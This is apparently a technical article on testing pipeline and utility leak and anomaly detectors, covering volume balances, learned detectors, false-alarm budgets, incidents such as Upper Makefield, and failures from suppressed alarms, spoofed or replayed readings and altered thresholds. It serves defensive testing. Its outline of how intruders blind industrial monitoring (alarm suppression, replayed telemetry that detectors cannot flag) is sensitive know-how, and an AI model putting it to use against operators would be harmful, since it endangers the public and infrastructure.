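# Testing AI leak and anomaly detection in pipelines and utilities against suppressed alerts, false sensor data, stale telemetry and changed thresholds

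## How leak and anomaly detection works, from sensor to control room

Pipeline leak detection means working out, mostly from instrument readings, that fluid is escaping from a pipe. Operators of oil, gas and water pipelines rely on software that compares the readings with those expected from an intact pipe. Anomaly detection is the wider task of spotting any unusual behaviour in such readings, whether caused by a leak, a failing pump, a broken sensor or an intruder in the control system. Water and power utilities also use it. Engineers in all these industries once wrote the rules for normal operation by hand, but they now use machine learning to fit some detectors to past data.

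The detector sits near the end of a long chain of instruments, radio links, databases and people. The control room screens can still show a healthy pipeline when an alarm reaches nobody, a sensor gives a wrong value, an old value appears in place of a new one, or an alarm limit differs from the one the engineers set. Following a single reading along the chain helps show where each of these faults can occur.

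### The path of a reading

A flow meter at the outlet of an oil pipeline turns the motion of the liquid into an electrical signal. A local controller at the station reads the signal, converts it into cubic metres per hour and keeps the latest value in memory. The controller may be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that also runs pumps and valves, or a remote terminal unit, which mostly collects readings and forwards them.

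The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system brings field readings to the control room and sends commands back. It fetches sensor readings every few seconds, or less often over a poor radio or satellite link. It displays each reading, checks it against simple high and low limits, and copies it to the historian, a database of time-stamped process readings. Historians often save space by dropping readings that barely differ from the last one stored, then filling the gap when a program requests the data. A detector that uses the historian may therefore receive a number that no instrument measured at the stated time.

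The detector computes a balance or a score from many such readings. If the result passes the alarm threshold, an alarm appears in the alarm list alongside those for pumps, tanks and lost communications. Someone on shift has to notice it, judge it and act.

Engineers call all of this operational technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, arranges it in levels: field devices at level 0, local controllers at 1, SCADA at 2, historians at 3 and the business network at 4 and 5. Predictive models typically run at the lower levels, some of them inside the local controllers, while large language models typically run in the business network. Data passes through more equipment before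 it reaches a detector at a higher level.

The person on shift in the control room matters as much as the rest of the detection system. *Leak Detection Study*, a report to the US pipeline regulator by Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012), calls that person the "true leak detector" and gives the technology a supporting role. The report's history of US spills partly supports this view. On hazardous-liquid lines between January 2010 and July 2012, leak-detection software identified the leak in 17 of the 86 releases where it was working. Those figures are old, and they cover both large spills and small ones that the software could hardly have caught.

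### Balancing what goes in against what comes out

The software in those 86 cases was computational pipeline monitoring (CPM), which infers leaks from flow, pressure and temperature readings. Its simplest form is bookkeeping. Over some period, usually an hour or a day,

imbalance = inflow − outflow − change in stored volume

The last term accounts for the varying amount of fluid in the pipeline. Higher pressure squeezes more liquid into the pipe and stretches its walls slightly, so inflow can exceed outflow for a while without a leak. Software estimates the stored volume from pressures and temperatures along the line.

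The example line, an invented pipeline, carries 1,000 m³/h. When nothing leaks, its hourly imbalance scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 3 m³/h, and an alarm sounds when the imbalance exceeds 10 m³/h. Suppose that in one hour 1,006 m³ enters, 992 m³ leaves, and the stored volume rises by 11 m³. The imbalance is 1,006 − 992 − 11 = 3 m³, which is ordinary noise. Without the storage term, it would have been 14 m³ and set off a false alarm.

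In the next hour, a leak of 20 m³/h opens. Now 1,000 m³ enters, 978 m³ leaves and the stored volume falls by 1 m³. The imbalance is 1,000 − 978 + 1 = 23 m³, which sets off the alarm.

Smaller leaks take longer to detect. Shaw and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the balancing period, because lost fluid keeps accumulating while the stored volume stays within a fairly narrow range. If the hourly errors on the example line are independent, their total over 24 hours has a standard deviation of 3 × √24, or about 15 m³. A threshold as strict as the hourly one is then 49 m³ a day, or roughly 2 m³/h. However, a longer balancing period does not average out a meter's bias. An outlet meter that reads 0.2% high hides a 2 m³/h leak for as long as the bias lasts.

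A statistical version of the balance, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running total of the evidence for a leak. Each hour it adds

(Δ / σ²) × (R − μ − Δ/2)

where R is the imbalance, μ its usual mean, σ its standard deviation and Δ the size of leak sought. With Δ = 6, σ = 3 and μ = 0, a leak-free hour lowers the total by 2 on average and an hour with a 6 m³/h leak raises it by 2. If the alarm limit is 7, such a leak raises an alarm after about four hours. The plain hourly threshold would catch it in only about one hour in eleven.

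In principle, an engineer calculates the alarm limit from the rates of false alarms and missed leaks that the company will accept. According to Shaw and colleagues, engineers usually instead run the system for two or three weeks on a pipeline they assume has no leaks, and adjust it until no alarm sounds. If the pipeline was already leaking during those weeks, the system will treat that leak as normal.

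### Pressure waves and models of the moving fluid

A leak also changes the pressure, and the most common check compares each pressure or flow reading with a fixed limit. This costs little because SCADA already does it, but it is insensitive near the ends of a line, where a leak barely changes the pressure. A refinement called pressure point analysis compares the average of recent readings with the average over a longer window. It treats the difference as abnormal if a statistical test finds it too large to be due to chance, rather than if it exceeds a fixed number of bars.

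When a leak opens suddenly, a drop in pressure travels away from it in both directions at about the speed of sound in the fluid. Its size is

Δp = −ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density, a the wave speed and Δv the sudden change in flow speed. For an oil of 850 kg/m³ and a wave speed of 1,000 m/s, a change of one centimetre per second gives a drop of 8,500 pascals, less than a tenth of atmospheric pressure. The detector looks for a fall that is fast enough and wave-like enough, and the difference in arrival time at two sensors gives the location. Timing therefore has to be good. If one sensor's clock is a second out, the estimated location moves by 500 m.

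The sharp front passes quickly, so the method works best with special electronics that sample tens or hundreds of times a second. Ordinary SCADA polling catches only the weaker disturbance that follows. A slow leak does not produce a sharp front.

Real-time transient models are the most elaborate of the physical methods. They continuously solve the equations for conservation of mass, momentum and energy, using measurements from the ends of the line to predict flow and pressure everywhere else. Software can treat a gap between prediction and measurement as a sign of a leak, or use the model only to improve the balance's estimate of how much fluid the line is storing. The model helps most during start-ups and changes of flow, when a plain balance performs worst. Shaw and colleagues found most gas companies wary of the method because it is complex to set up and very unreliable when badly calibrated.

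### Learned detectors

A learned detector is a model fitted to past readings. It gives each new reading or time window an anomaly score, with higher scores for more unusual data. Engineers often set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on leak-free data. Three designs are common.

Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the readings normally vary together. It projects each new set of readings onto those directions, and the score is the squared distance between the readings and their projection. For two flow meters that normally agree, the score is (inflow − outflow)² / 2, which is the old volume balance in another form. With fifty sensors, the method also picks up relations that nobody specified. A reading well within its usual range can still produce a high score if it no longer fits the others.

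An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a window of readings into a short code and reconstructs the window from it. Because it is trained only on normal data, it reconstructs normal windows well and abnormal ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. Forecasting networks predict the next reading from the preceding ones, and their anomaly score is the difference between the forecast and the measurement. They detect sudden changes better than slow drift, because the readings used to make the forecast already include the drift.

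All three measure how much the data differ from past data, not whether the data are accurate, so false readings that resemble past data get a low score.

Vickers and Spidle (2022), in *Improving the Reliability, Detection and Accuracy Capabilities of Existing Leak Detection Systems*, tested an autoencoder on about 700,000 samples from three pipeline operators. The data included 24 test withdrawals, in which an operator draws product from the line to imitate a leak. The existing CPM system was more accurate at operator A, and the autoencoder was more accurate at operator B. However, the presentation gives two very different sets of counts for operator B. In one, the autoencoder flagged 323 of 766 withdrawal samples with no false alarms, while the existing system flagged 36. In the other, the existing system flagged all 89 withdrawal samples and the autoencoder only 40. The autoencoder still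 had the higher accuracy in that second set (78% against 71%) because it raised fewer false alarms on the far more numerous normal samples, which makes accuracy a poor guide when leaks are this rare.

*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) tested detectors for lines that carry gas and liquid together, using operating conditions absent from the training data. A pipeline can enter such conditions when its product or flow rate changes. The main model raised a false alarm in 34.1% of leak-free windows and missed 10.2% of leaks. Even at one window an hour, that would be about eight false alarms a day. A neural network with similar overall accuracy had a false-alarm rate of 16.4%.

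### Where operators meet AI today

Machine learning reaches most control rooms through commercial leak-detection products, and much of the public information comes from their sellers. Emerson's *DeltaV™ PipelineManager™ Software for Analytical Leak Detection* offers machine learning and statistics for lines where transient models work less well, and sends its alarms to SCADA. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Flowstate Launches Leak Detection System for Gas, CO₂ Pipelines* describes a learned system for gas and carbon dioxide lines that runs on standard SCADA data. Neither kind of product necessarily brings new sensors with it, so the learned detector often shares its inputs with the system it supplements. (Some operators do add separate sensing outside the pipe, such as fibre-optic cable.)

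AI also sorts alarms from other systems. *AI-Enhanced Multi-Method Pipeline Monitoring*, a notice in Water Online for a June 2026 webinar, gives the instrument maker KROHNE's description of a transient model followed by a second stage that filters out false alarms, now with "Artificial Intelligence Optimization". Pipewise's *AI's Role in the Next Generation of Pipeline Operations and Leak Detection* reports that a Canadian crude-oil operator had more than 30 nuisance alarms a week and that AI-based classification cut alarm volume by 72%. If the vendor's figures are right, the control room now deals with eight or nine alarms a week, which is a real improvement as long as none of the removed alarms was a leak. This kind of filter acts as a second detector after the first, and if it mistakes a real leak for a false alarm, the control room receives no alarm.

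The balance is harder to calculate for water utilities, because thousands of customers draw water at times that aren't recorded. Utilities commonly divide the network into zones, meter the flow into each, and look for a rise late at night, when people use little water. Power utilities run similar checks. The currents flowing into a junction must sum to zero, and voltages and flows across the grid must be consistent with one another. In both industries, readings pass through the same kinds of controllers, SCADA systems and historians as on a pipeline, and much the same things can go wrong.

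### Four failures along the path

The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates pipelines in that state, lists sensitivity, reliability, accuracy and robustness as four measures of a CPM system. Robustness is how the system responds to noise and to missing or bad data, and routine operation tests it the least of the four. The hour when the example line had a 20 m³/h leak and showed an imbalance of 23 m³ illustrates how robustness can fail.

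A **suppressed alert** is an alarm that should reach a person who can act, but that someone or something filters out, silences, loses or dismisses after the detector raises it. In this case, the software correctly computes 23 m³ and raises the alarm, but nobody responds.

**False sensor data** enter at the meter, the local controller or the link to SCADA. If the outlet meter shows 993 m³ when 978 m³ went through, the calculated imbalance is 8 m³, and the detector is working correctly on its inputs when it raises no alarm.

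**Stale telemetry**, meaning old values that the system presents as current, usually enters between the local controller and the detector. If the outflow reading stays at the previous hour's 992 m³, the imbalance is 9 m³, again just under the threshold. A replay, which substitutes recorded readings for live ones, is harder to spot because the values still fluctuate with natural noise.

**Changed thresholds** are changes to the detector's own settings. With the limit set at 25 m³/h, the software computes an hourly imbalance of 23 m³ and raises no alarm. Retraining a learned detector on bad data can have the same effect without anyone changing the limit.

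Each failure can result from an accident, a well-meant action or an attack. The table gives typical cases, with the nearest entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

| Failure | Fault | Well-meant change | Attack | Nearest MITRE entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed alerts | The alarm server drops messages during a flood of alarms | The shift silences a nuisance alarm and forgets it | An intruder stops alarms from reaching the control room | Alarm Suppression (T0878) |
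| False sensor data | A meter drifts out of calibration | A technician leaves a simulated value in place after maintenance | An intruder sends invented readings | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message (T1692.002) |
| Stale telemetry | A radio link fails and SCADA keeps the last value | An engineer slows the polling to save bandwidth | An intruder blocks or replays readings | Block Operational Technology Message: Reporting Message (T1691.002) |
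| Changed thresholds | A software update restores default settings | A team raises the limit to reduce false alarms | An intruder edits the limit | Modify Alarm Settings (T0838) |

The catalogue covers only deliberate acts, so a test plan based on it alone would miss the two middle columns. It also fits stale telemetry only loosely. MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026) concerns messages that never arrive, which produce a stale reading only if the receiving system keeps showing the last value. Entry numbers also differ between editions. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, that release introduced sub-techniques to the industrial part of the catalogue, and older documents list the entries for false and blocked readings as Spoof Reporting Message (T0856) and Block Reporting Message (T0804). The current edition dates from 13 October 2026 and has 78 industrial techniques,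 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Several describe the result in the control room instead of the method. In Manipulation of View (T0832) the display is wrong, while in Denial of View (T0815) and Loss of View (T0829) it is missing, temporarily or permanently.

Well-meant changes probably deserve more attention than they get. In a case study from Emerson, an oil and gas producer in Calgary received about 40 leak alarms a month, very few of them real, and field staff began to ignore them. The company then tried taking readings less often and considered allowing a 10% margin when comparing volumes in and out. People were trying to make the system usable, but ignoring alarms suppresses alerts, less frequent readings make the data older, and a 10% margin would change the threshold. On the example line, that margin would be 100 m³/h, ten times the existing threshold.

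Such attacks have also happened in practice. In 2000 an intruder interfered with the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia. He suppressed alarm reports to the central computer (MITRE, *Alarm Suppression*, 2020), disabled the alarms at four pumping stations (MITRE, *Modify Alarm Settings*, 2020) and sent false data by two-way radio (MITRE, *Unauthorized Message*, 2026). In the 2024 FrostyGoop attack on district heating in Lviv, Ukraine, the attackers made controllers report incorrect measurements (MITRE, *Modify Parameter*).

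Staff can notice some attacks because their screens go dead. The FBI warned that water utilities in at least seven US states had reported incidents since 27 July 2026 in which intruders changed the addresses and passwords of controllers, and the utilities lost monitoring and control. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies, describes a campaign that was harder to notice. Intruders manipulated the data on operators' displays and also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without operators being warned. A test that introduces only one failure at a time would not reproduce this combination.

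## Setting up the tests and measuring normal performance

A tester first needs to know how well the detector works when nothing is wrong with it. If the detector misses a leak while the outlet meter gives false readings, those readings may be the cause, or the leak may have been too small for the detector to find anyway. The tester can tell which only with a record of normal performance.

### Three stages of testing

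The work starts in a test copy, a duplicate of the detector and its data feed that is isolated from live control. The copy has the same software version, model file, alarm limits and filters as the original, and it receives recorded readings at their original pace. Ideally the readings come from SCADA, because the historian may have dropped some and filled the gaps. The recording should keep the time stamps and any flags that mark a reading as doubtful.

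In the first run, the engineers change nothing. Over a month of recorded data, the copy should raise the same alarms at the same times as the original did in the control room. If it doesn't, the two systems differ in some way that could explain any later result.

The engineers can then add leaks to the recording. On the example line, the simplest way is to subtract 5 m³/h from every outflow reading after a chosen moment. This is enough to test a plain volume balance, but a real leak also lowers the pressure and changes the stored volume. If only the flow changes, a learned detector may raise an alarm because the combination of readings is one that no real leak would produce, and the test will overstate the detector's sensitivity. A transient model can calculate matching changes for all the readings.

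For a learned detector, the engineers should also fit the model on the oldest data, set the threshold on a later period and test on the latest. If they pick test hours at random from the whole recording, nearly identical neighbouring hours end up in the training data, and the detector performs better in the test than it will on new data.

A test copy allows hundreds of trials, exact repeats and any amount of interference with the data at no risk to the pipeline, so tests of all four failures belong there. But recorded data cannot respond to changes made during a test. If the test changes a valve command, the recorded flow stays as it was, and no one on shift has to decide whether to stop the pumps.

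In the second stage, the detector runs alongside live operation but has no authority over it. It receives live readings over a one-way link, and its alarms go to an engineer's log, not the control room. The framework Vickers and Spidle prepared for pipeline operators follows the same sequence. An operator trains the model on historical data, checks it against known withdrawals and the old system's alarms, and then connects it to a live data stream, with the prediction error and alarm threshold displayed.

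Running the detector live shows how many false alarms it raises with this season's temperatures, a new product in the line, or late readings. The trial provides little evidence about how well it detects leaks, because most lines will not leak during that time. The company has to decide beforehand what an engineer should do if an alarm in the log looks real. Phoning the control room spoils the trial, but letting a leak continue would be much worse.

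The third stage is a controlled withdrawal from the real line. Staff open a valve and draw a metered flow into a tank or truck. Only this stage tests the meters, radio links, SCADA, detector and operators on shift together, and it tests the operators only if they don't know when the withdrawal will start. Vickers and Spidle used 24 withdrawals ranging from 0.4% to 4.5% of the flow at the time, equivalent to 4 to 45 m³/h on the example line.

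Withdrawals are expensive, so there are never many. They usually start suddenly, at an existing valve, while the flow is steady, so they reveal little about a crack that grows slowly between two stations or a leak that opens during start-up. Nobody should falsify readings or silence alarms on the live line to make the test harder. Withdrawals are more useful for checking the test copy. If the copy predicts an imbalance of 20 m³/h and the real line shows 12, the engineers should correct the copy before they trust its other results.

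### A false-alarm budget fixed in advance

Any detector will catch every leak if the threshold is low enough. On the example line, a leak of 5 m³/h takes about 21 hours on average to set off the alarm at the usual limit of 10 m³/h. Lowering the limit to 5 m³/h would cut this to two hours but cause more than one false alarm a day. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the test leaks can also pick whichever value gives the best result.

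Before testing, the control room agrees on a false-alarm budget, which is the rate of false alarms it will accept. Engineers set the detector's threshold to meet that budget on leak-free data, and only then count how many leaks the detector finds.

The number of false alarms operators have to handle depends on how often the detector makes a decision as well as on its percentage false-alarm rate. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year, and a rate of 1% means about 29 a day. The example line's alarm has a false-alarm rate of 0.043% per decision, but it makes only one decision an hour, so it raises a false alarm about every 97 days. At 30-second intervals, the same rate would produce more than one a day.

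The false-alarm budget should cover the whole control room. Suppose a shift that watches ten lines will accept one false leak alarm a week. Each line may then raise one every ten weeks. If the detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, that is one false alarm in about 200,000 decisions, or 0.0005%. Ten weeks of leak-free data from one line would contain only about one score high enough to trigger an alarm, which is too few to place the threshold reliably. Neighbouring readings also resemble each other, so false alarms tend to come in bursts, and the company needs to agree whether to count a burst as one alarm or count each alarm in it separately.

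Summary scores also hide the workload from false alarms. At operator C, Vickers and Spidle's autoencoder flagged 11 of 21 withdrawal samples, but also 487 of 2,019 normal samples, or 24%. At one decision every 30 seconds, that would be nearly 700 false alarms a day. Its accuracy was still 76%, and its weighted F1 (a common summary of missed events and false alarms) was 0.85.

### Eleven detectors at the same budget

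In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) chose an alarm budget of 0.1% before seeing any results and tested 11 detectors at that budget. The tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 data channels, and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels.

The detectors fall into four families:

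- Classical: principal component analysis; Hotelling's T², which measures how far a set of readings lies from the centre of the normal data; isolation forest, which scores readings by how easily random splits separate them from the rest; and a change-point detector, which looks at how fast each channel changes.
- Neural: an autoencoder and a forecasting network.
- Dependency: a Bayesian network and a detector that checks whether channels still vary together in their usual way.
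- Causal: three methods that try to learn which channels influence which others.

Each detector trained only on normal data from the process it monitored. Blakely then altered recorded data in nine ways, each at four levels of severity. The same alterations were used for both processes, though two of the nine need equipment that the simulated plant lacks. The main results are for the second level of severity, at which the altered values are well outside normal operation but within each channel's permitted range, so they would not trigger a simple high or low alarm.

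For eight of the nine disturbances, the table gives the share of altered samples that the best detector in each family flagged.

| Disturbance | Real loop: classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal | Simulator: classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors shift together | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Flow readings oscillate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
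| Small setpoint changes resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| A control loop moves towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Linked sensors shift consistently | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sensors stick at an abnormal value | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | – | – | – |
| Readings grow noisier | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
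| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the simulator, at least one classical detector flagged every altered sample in six of the seven disturbances. The classical family also did well on the real loop, except with oscillating flow, where its best detection rate fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The neural family's performance fell much more overall. For example, it flagged every sample of slow drift on the simulator but only a tenth of them on the loop.

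The ninth disturbance, a replay of earlier readings, had a detection rate of zero in every family on both processes because the replayed data are real readings from normal operation. Neither tightening the budget nor using a larger model changes that rate.

The table overstates every family's performance to some extent, because it picks the best member separately for each disturbance, and an operator cannot know in advance which disturbance will occur. The classical family has the most members to pick from. The table's figures are also shares of samples, not of events. An hour of altered flow contains 120 samples at 30-second intervals, so a rate of 0.06 would still flag about seven of them. The rate does not show whether operators on shift would act on seven scattered alarms.

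The change-point detector did worse than chance on sensors stuck at a fixed value. Blakely measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an altered sample scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector scored between 0.440 and 0.447, ranking stuck sensors as slightly less suspicious than healthy ones, because a stuck sensor lacks the noise that a healthy one always has. On the same data, principal component analysis scored 1.0000 and the autoencoder 0.9652, because both compare the value itself with its normal level. The change-point detector also missed constant offsets, which don't change the difference between consecutive readings. Averaging the scores over all nine disturbances would hide both weaknesses.

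Ordinary limit alarms raised no false alarms, but they detected too little to be a substitute. Across the eight disturbances they could respond to, their median detection rate was zero at the first three severity levels and 0.109 at the fourth.

The ranking of the detectors carried over from the simulator to the loop somewhat better than the rates did. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs swapped order. Blakely describes the association as positive but not statistically secure, because it weakens under other reasonable ways of pooling the results. A simulator may therefore help to shortlist detectors, but it can't show how many leaks the chosen detector will find on a particular line.

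Blakely lists several limits to these findings:

- The two processes differ in much more than whether they are simulated, so the study cannot show that simulation caused the gap.
- In the sodium loop's record, 96.4% of the segments were steady operation and none were start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects learned models to do relatively better on a plant that often changes state.
- The disturbances were synthetic, and none adapted to the detector. A determined attacker could do more.
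- Changes to valves and setpoints had no effect on the rest of the recorded process.
- The test period lay inside the training period, and the thresholds came from data that the detectors had already used.
- Each detector had one configuration, and four of them received only some of the channels.

The training and test data overlap, which probably makes the false-alarm rate look lower than it would be on new data. This matters most to anyone who wants to copy the method. Neither process in the study is a pipeline, but the study is still useful to pipeline operators, mainly as a reason to demand results from their own line at their own budget.

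### How long a leak runs before the alarm

The example line is simple enough to work out by hand. With noise of 3 m³/h and a limit of 10 m³/h, an hour without a leak sets off the alarm with probability

P(Z > 10/3) = 0.00043

where Z is a standard normal variable. If the hours are independent, the average wait for a false alarm is 1/0.00043, or about 2,330 hours, which is 97 days.

A leak of 5 m³/h moves the average imbalance up to 5. The noise now has to add only another 5 m³/h to reach the limit, and the probability becomes

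P(Z > (10 − 5)/3) = 0.048

The average wait is 1/0.048, or about 21 hours, and the line loses about 105 m³ in that time. The wait varies widely by chance. Half of such leaks would set off the alarm within 15 hours, but one in twenty would run for more than 61 hours and lose over 300 m³.

| Leak (m³/h) | Chance of an alarm in any one hour | Average hours to alarm | Average loss (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
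| 2 | 0.4% | 261 | 522 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 21 | 105 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 15 | 95% | 1.05 | 16 |
| 20 | 99.96% | 1 | 20 |

The smallest leak in the table loses by far the most fluid before anyone knows about it. A test plan that focuses on large leaks will miss this.

The table's weakest assumption is that each hour's error is independent of the last. A meter that reads slightly high this hour will probably read high in the next, so false alarms and misses cluster, and some leaks go undetected far longer than the table suggests. Running the same leak through the test copy from many starting hours gives a more realistic spread of detection delays.

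### How many test leaks a claim needs

Suppose a company wants to show that its detector misses fewer than 5% of leaks of a certain size. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of detecting n leaks in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 test leaks without a miss support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate below 1% takes 299 test leaks without a miss. If the detector misses one leak, the 5% claim needs 93 test leaks in total.

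The company has to define a miss before testing starts. With a 24-hour limit, a healthy alarm on the example line would still miss 31% of 5 m³/h leaks, so one missed test withdrawal of that size does not mean the system is broken, and one detection is only weak evidence that it works. A detector that meets the requirement may also fail the trial. With a one-hour limit, the alarm misses 4.8% of 15 m³/h leaks, just inside the target, but it has only about a 6% chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. At 20 m³/h, the chance is over 97%.

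Samples from the same withdrawal do not count as separate trials. Operator B gave Vickers and Spidle a year of data with more than 500,000 samples, but only two withdrawals. Even if the detector had caught both, its true miss rate could have been as high as 78%. If it had caught all 24 withdrawals from the three operators, the upper limit would have been 12%, but only if a single miss rate made sense for three different companies' lines.

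Making 59 real withdrawals of 5 m³/h is impractical. At an average of 21 hours each, they would take more than 50 days and remove some 6,200 m³ of product. The numbers therefore have to come from the test copy, with a few real withdrawals to confirm that the copy behaves like the line.

Measuring the false alarm rate also takes a long trial. To show at 95% confidence that false alarms occur no more than once in 97 days, the detector would have to run alongside live operation for about 291 days without raising one. Shaw and colleagues found that tuning commonly lasts two or three weeks, which is much too short. Three weeks without a false alarm would show, at the same confidence, only that they occur no more than once a week.

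### Estimating the smallest detectable leak

Suppliers often quote a single figure for the smallest leak a system can find, such as 1% of flow. Engineers cannot check this figure unless it comes with a time limit, a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and the operating conditions. They can estimate the smallest detectable leak in three ways.

Calculation is the cheapest of them. If the errors in the readings are independent, their variances add. On the example line, standard deviations of 2 m³/h for each of the two flow meters and 1 m³/h for the change in stored volume give

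√(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 m³/h

To set off the alarm in the first hour 95% of the time, a leak must exceed the limit by 1.645 standard deviations, so the smallest detectable leak is 10 + 1.645 × 3, or about 15 m³/h. With the daily limit of 49 m³, the equivalent figure is about 3 m³/h. Because daily checking involves far fewer decisions, the limit could drop to 34 m³ with the same rate of one false alarm in 97 days, and the smallest detectable leak would then be about 2.4 m³/h. The industry standards that Shaw and colleagues analyse include API 1149, which covers how uncertainty in pipeline measurements affects the leaks a system can detect.

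An engineer can do this kind of calculation before the pipeline is built, but it leaves out constant meter bias and anything else the engineer did not think of.

Recorded data includes those unexpected effects. In the test copy, the engineer adds leaks of increasing size at many different times and notes the size at which the detector finds 95% of them within the time limit. The engineer should work out this size separately for each operating condition, because a single figure for the whole year would hide the differences. If the standard deviation on the example line rose to 9 m³/h during start-ups, the alarm limit would have to rise to 30 m³/h to keep the same false-alarm rate, and the smallest leak detectable in an hour would be about 45 m³/h.

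Test withdrawals are the most convincing evidence but also the scarcest. Each one shows only whether the system detected it, so a few cannot locate the detection limit precisely, but they can show that an estimate is wrong. If the calculated limit is 15 m³/h and the system misses three withdrawals of 25 m³/h, some part of the real detection chain is not working as the engineers assumed.

### A leak below the limit at Upper Makefield

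Some leaks are too small to detect with any reasonable adjustment of a volume balance. In January 2025, Sunoco Pipeline, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, found jet fuel dripping from its 14-inch Twin Oaks line in Upper Makefield, Pennsylvania. The fuel had reached drinking-water wells. Energy Transfer told neighbours in *Questions from Mt. Eyre Residents* (2025) that a CPM system monitored the line, and called the system the most advanced available.

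The *Notice of Proposed Safety Order* (2025) gives preliminary findings from the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). The fuel had leaked for at least 16 months from a spot where a steel sleeve fitted in 1995 reinforced a dent. Sunoco estimated the loss at 156 barrels. A resident had complained of the taste and smell of fuel in well water by September 2023, and three more odour complaints followed in 2024. Technicians probed the ground with gas detectors, dug up about 25 feet of the pipe and found nothing. The company considered the results of two four-hour pressure tests acceptable. In these tests, the operator shuts in the line and watches for a fall in pressure. The search that located the drip began after a state agency reported kerosene in a well.

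PHMSA referred to the company's "apparent inability to effectively detect the leak", but its notice does not give the CPM system's alarm threshold. We can therefore only infer that the leak was too small for the system to detect, though the numbers strongly support this. The 156 barrels are about 25 m³, or roughly 2 litres an hour on average over 16 months. The hourly noise on the example line is more than a thousand times larger. Even if that noise were purely random and the engineers could lengthen the balancing period without limit, the leak would take about 2,600 years to stand out from it.

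The start date and the volume are both uncertain, and the leak may have grown over time. If the true average leak rate were a hundred times higher, the same ideal calculation would give about three months. But a leak of 0.2 m³/h is only 0.02% of the example line's flow, and a tiny bias in either meter would hide it.

The pressure tests had much the same problem. With typical values for jet fuel and steel pipe, a leak of 2 litres an hour would have lowered the pressure in an isolated 10 km section by a little over 1 psi in four hours. Cooling the fuel by a hundredth of a degree Celsius would have had the same effect, so a passed test could rule out a much larger leak but not this one. PolicyRisk's *PHMSA Warns of Risks in Pipeline Repair Sleeves* summarises a later bulletin in which the regulator, PHMSA, warns operators that both SCADA and static pressure tests may miss small leaks at such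 sleeves.

In PHMSA's *Consent Agreement* (2025), Sunoco agreed to investigate when the leak began and then evaluate its leak detection, including the limits on the quantities it can detect. The agreement is not a finding that the company broke the law. Outside specialists must facilitate both the investigation and the evaluation. Neither report appears to be public, so the actual detection limit of the Twin Oaks system remains unknown.

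WHYY's *Federal regulator requires Energy Transfer to inspect, repair pipelines* (2026) describes a September 2026 order issued after 600 gallons of crude oil leaked from another repair sleeve on an Energy Transfer line in Michigan. PHMSA cited an "apparent inability" to detect both leaks and concluded that the risk extended across the company's whole system. Undetected leaks can also be large. The 2025 notice mentions a crack under a sleeve in Huntersville, North Carolina, that released 28,571 barrels of gasoline before it was discovered in 2020. That operator's leak detection system had not detected it either.

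## Testing for suppressed alerts

The fuel leak at Upper Makefield was probably too small to raise an alarm. A larger leak does raise one, but oil can still escape for hours if nobody receives the alarm or the people who receive it don't believe it. In San Pedro Bay, California, in 2021 and at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, leak-detection software raised alarms many hours before the pipeline company knew that oil was escaping. Both systems would have passed a test of the software alone, so the test also has to check whether the alarm reaches the person on shift and what that person does about it.

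### Where alarms go missing

Shift operators can shelve an alarm, which silences it for a set time, or inhibit it, which silences it until someone switches it back on. They usually have a good reason, such as maintenance work that sets off the same harmless alarm every minute. Inhibition becomes a problem when it covers alarms the work doesn't affect or continues after the work is finished.

On 19 May 2015, Plains Pipeline's Line 901 ruptured in Santa Barbara County, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Failures that led to Santa Barbara oil spill were ‘completely unacceptable’* (2016), a PHMSA official said the shift operator, in Midland, Texas, had been busy with an unrelated problem and asked his supervisor to inhibit the alarms. The line failed at the same time, and the operator eventually learned of it by telephone. The U.S. Department of Transportation states that the inhibited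 alarm could have helped staff recognise the rupture, though it might not have been enough. PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* states that the leak-detection system could not track the stored volume along the whole line and that staff lacked formal training on its alarms.

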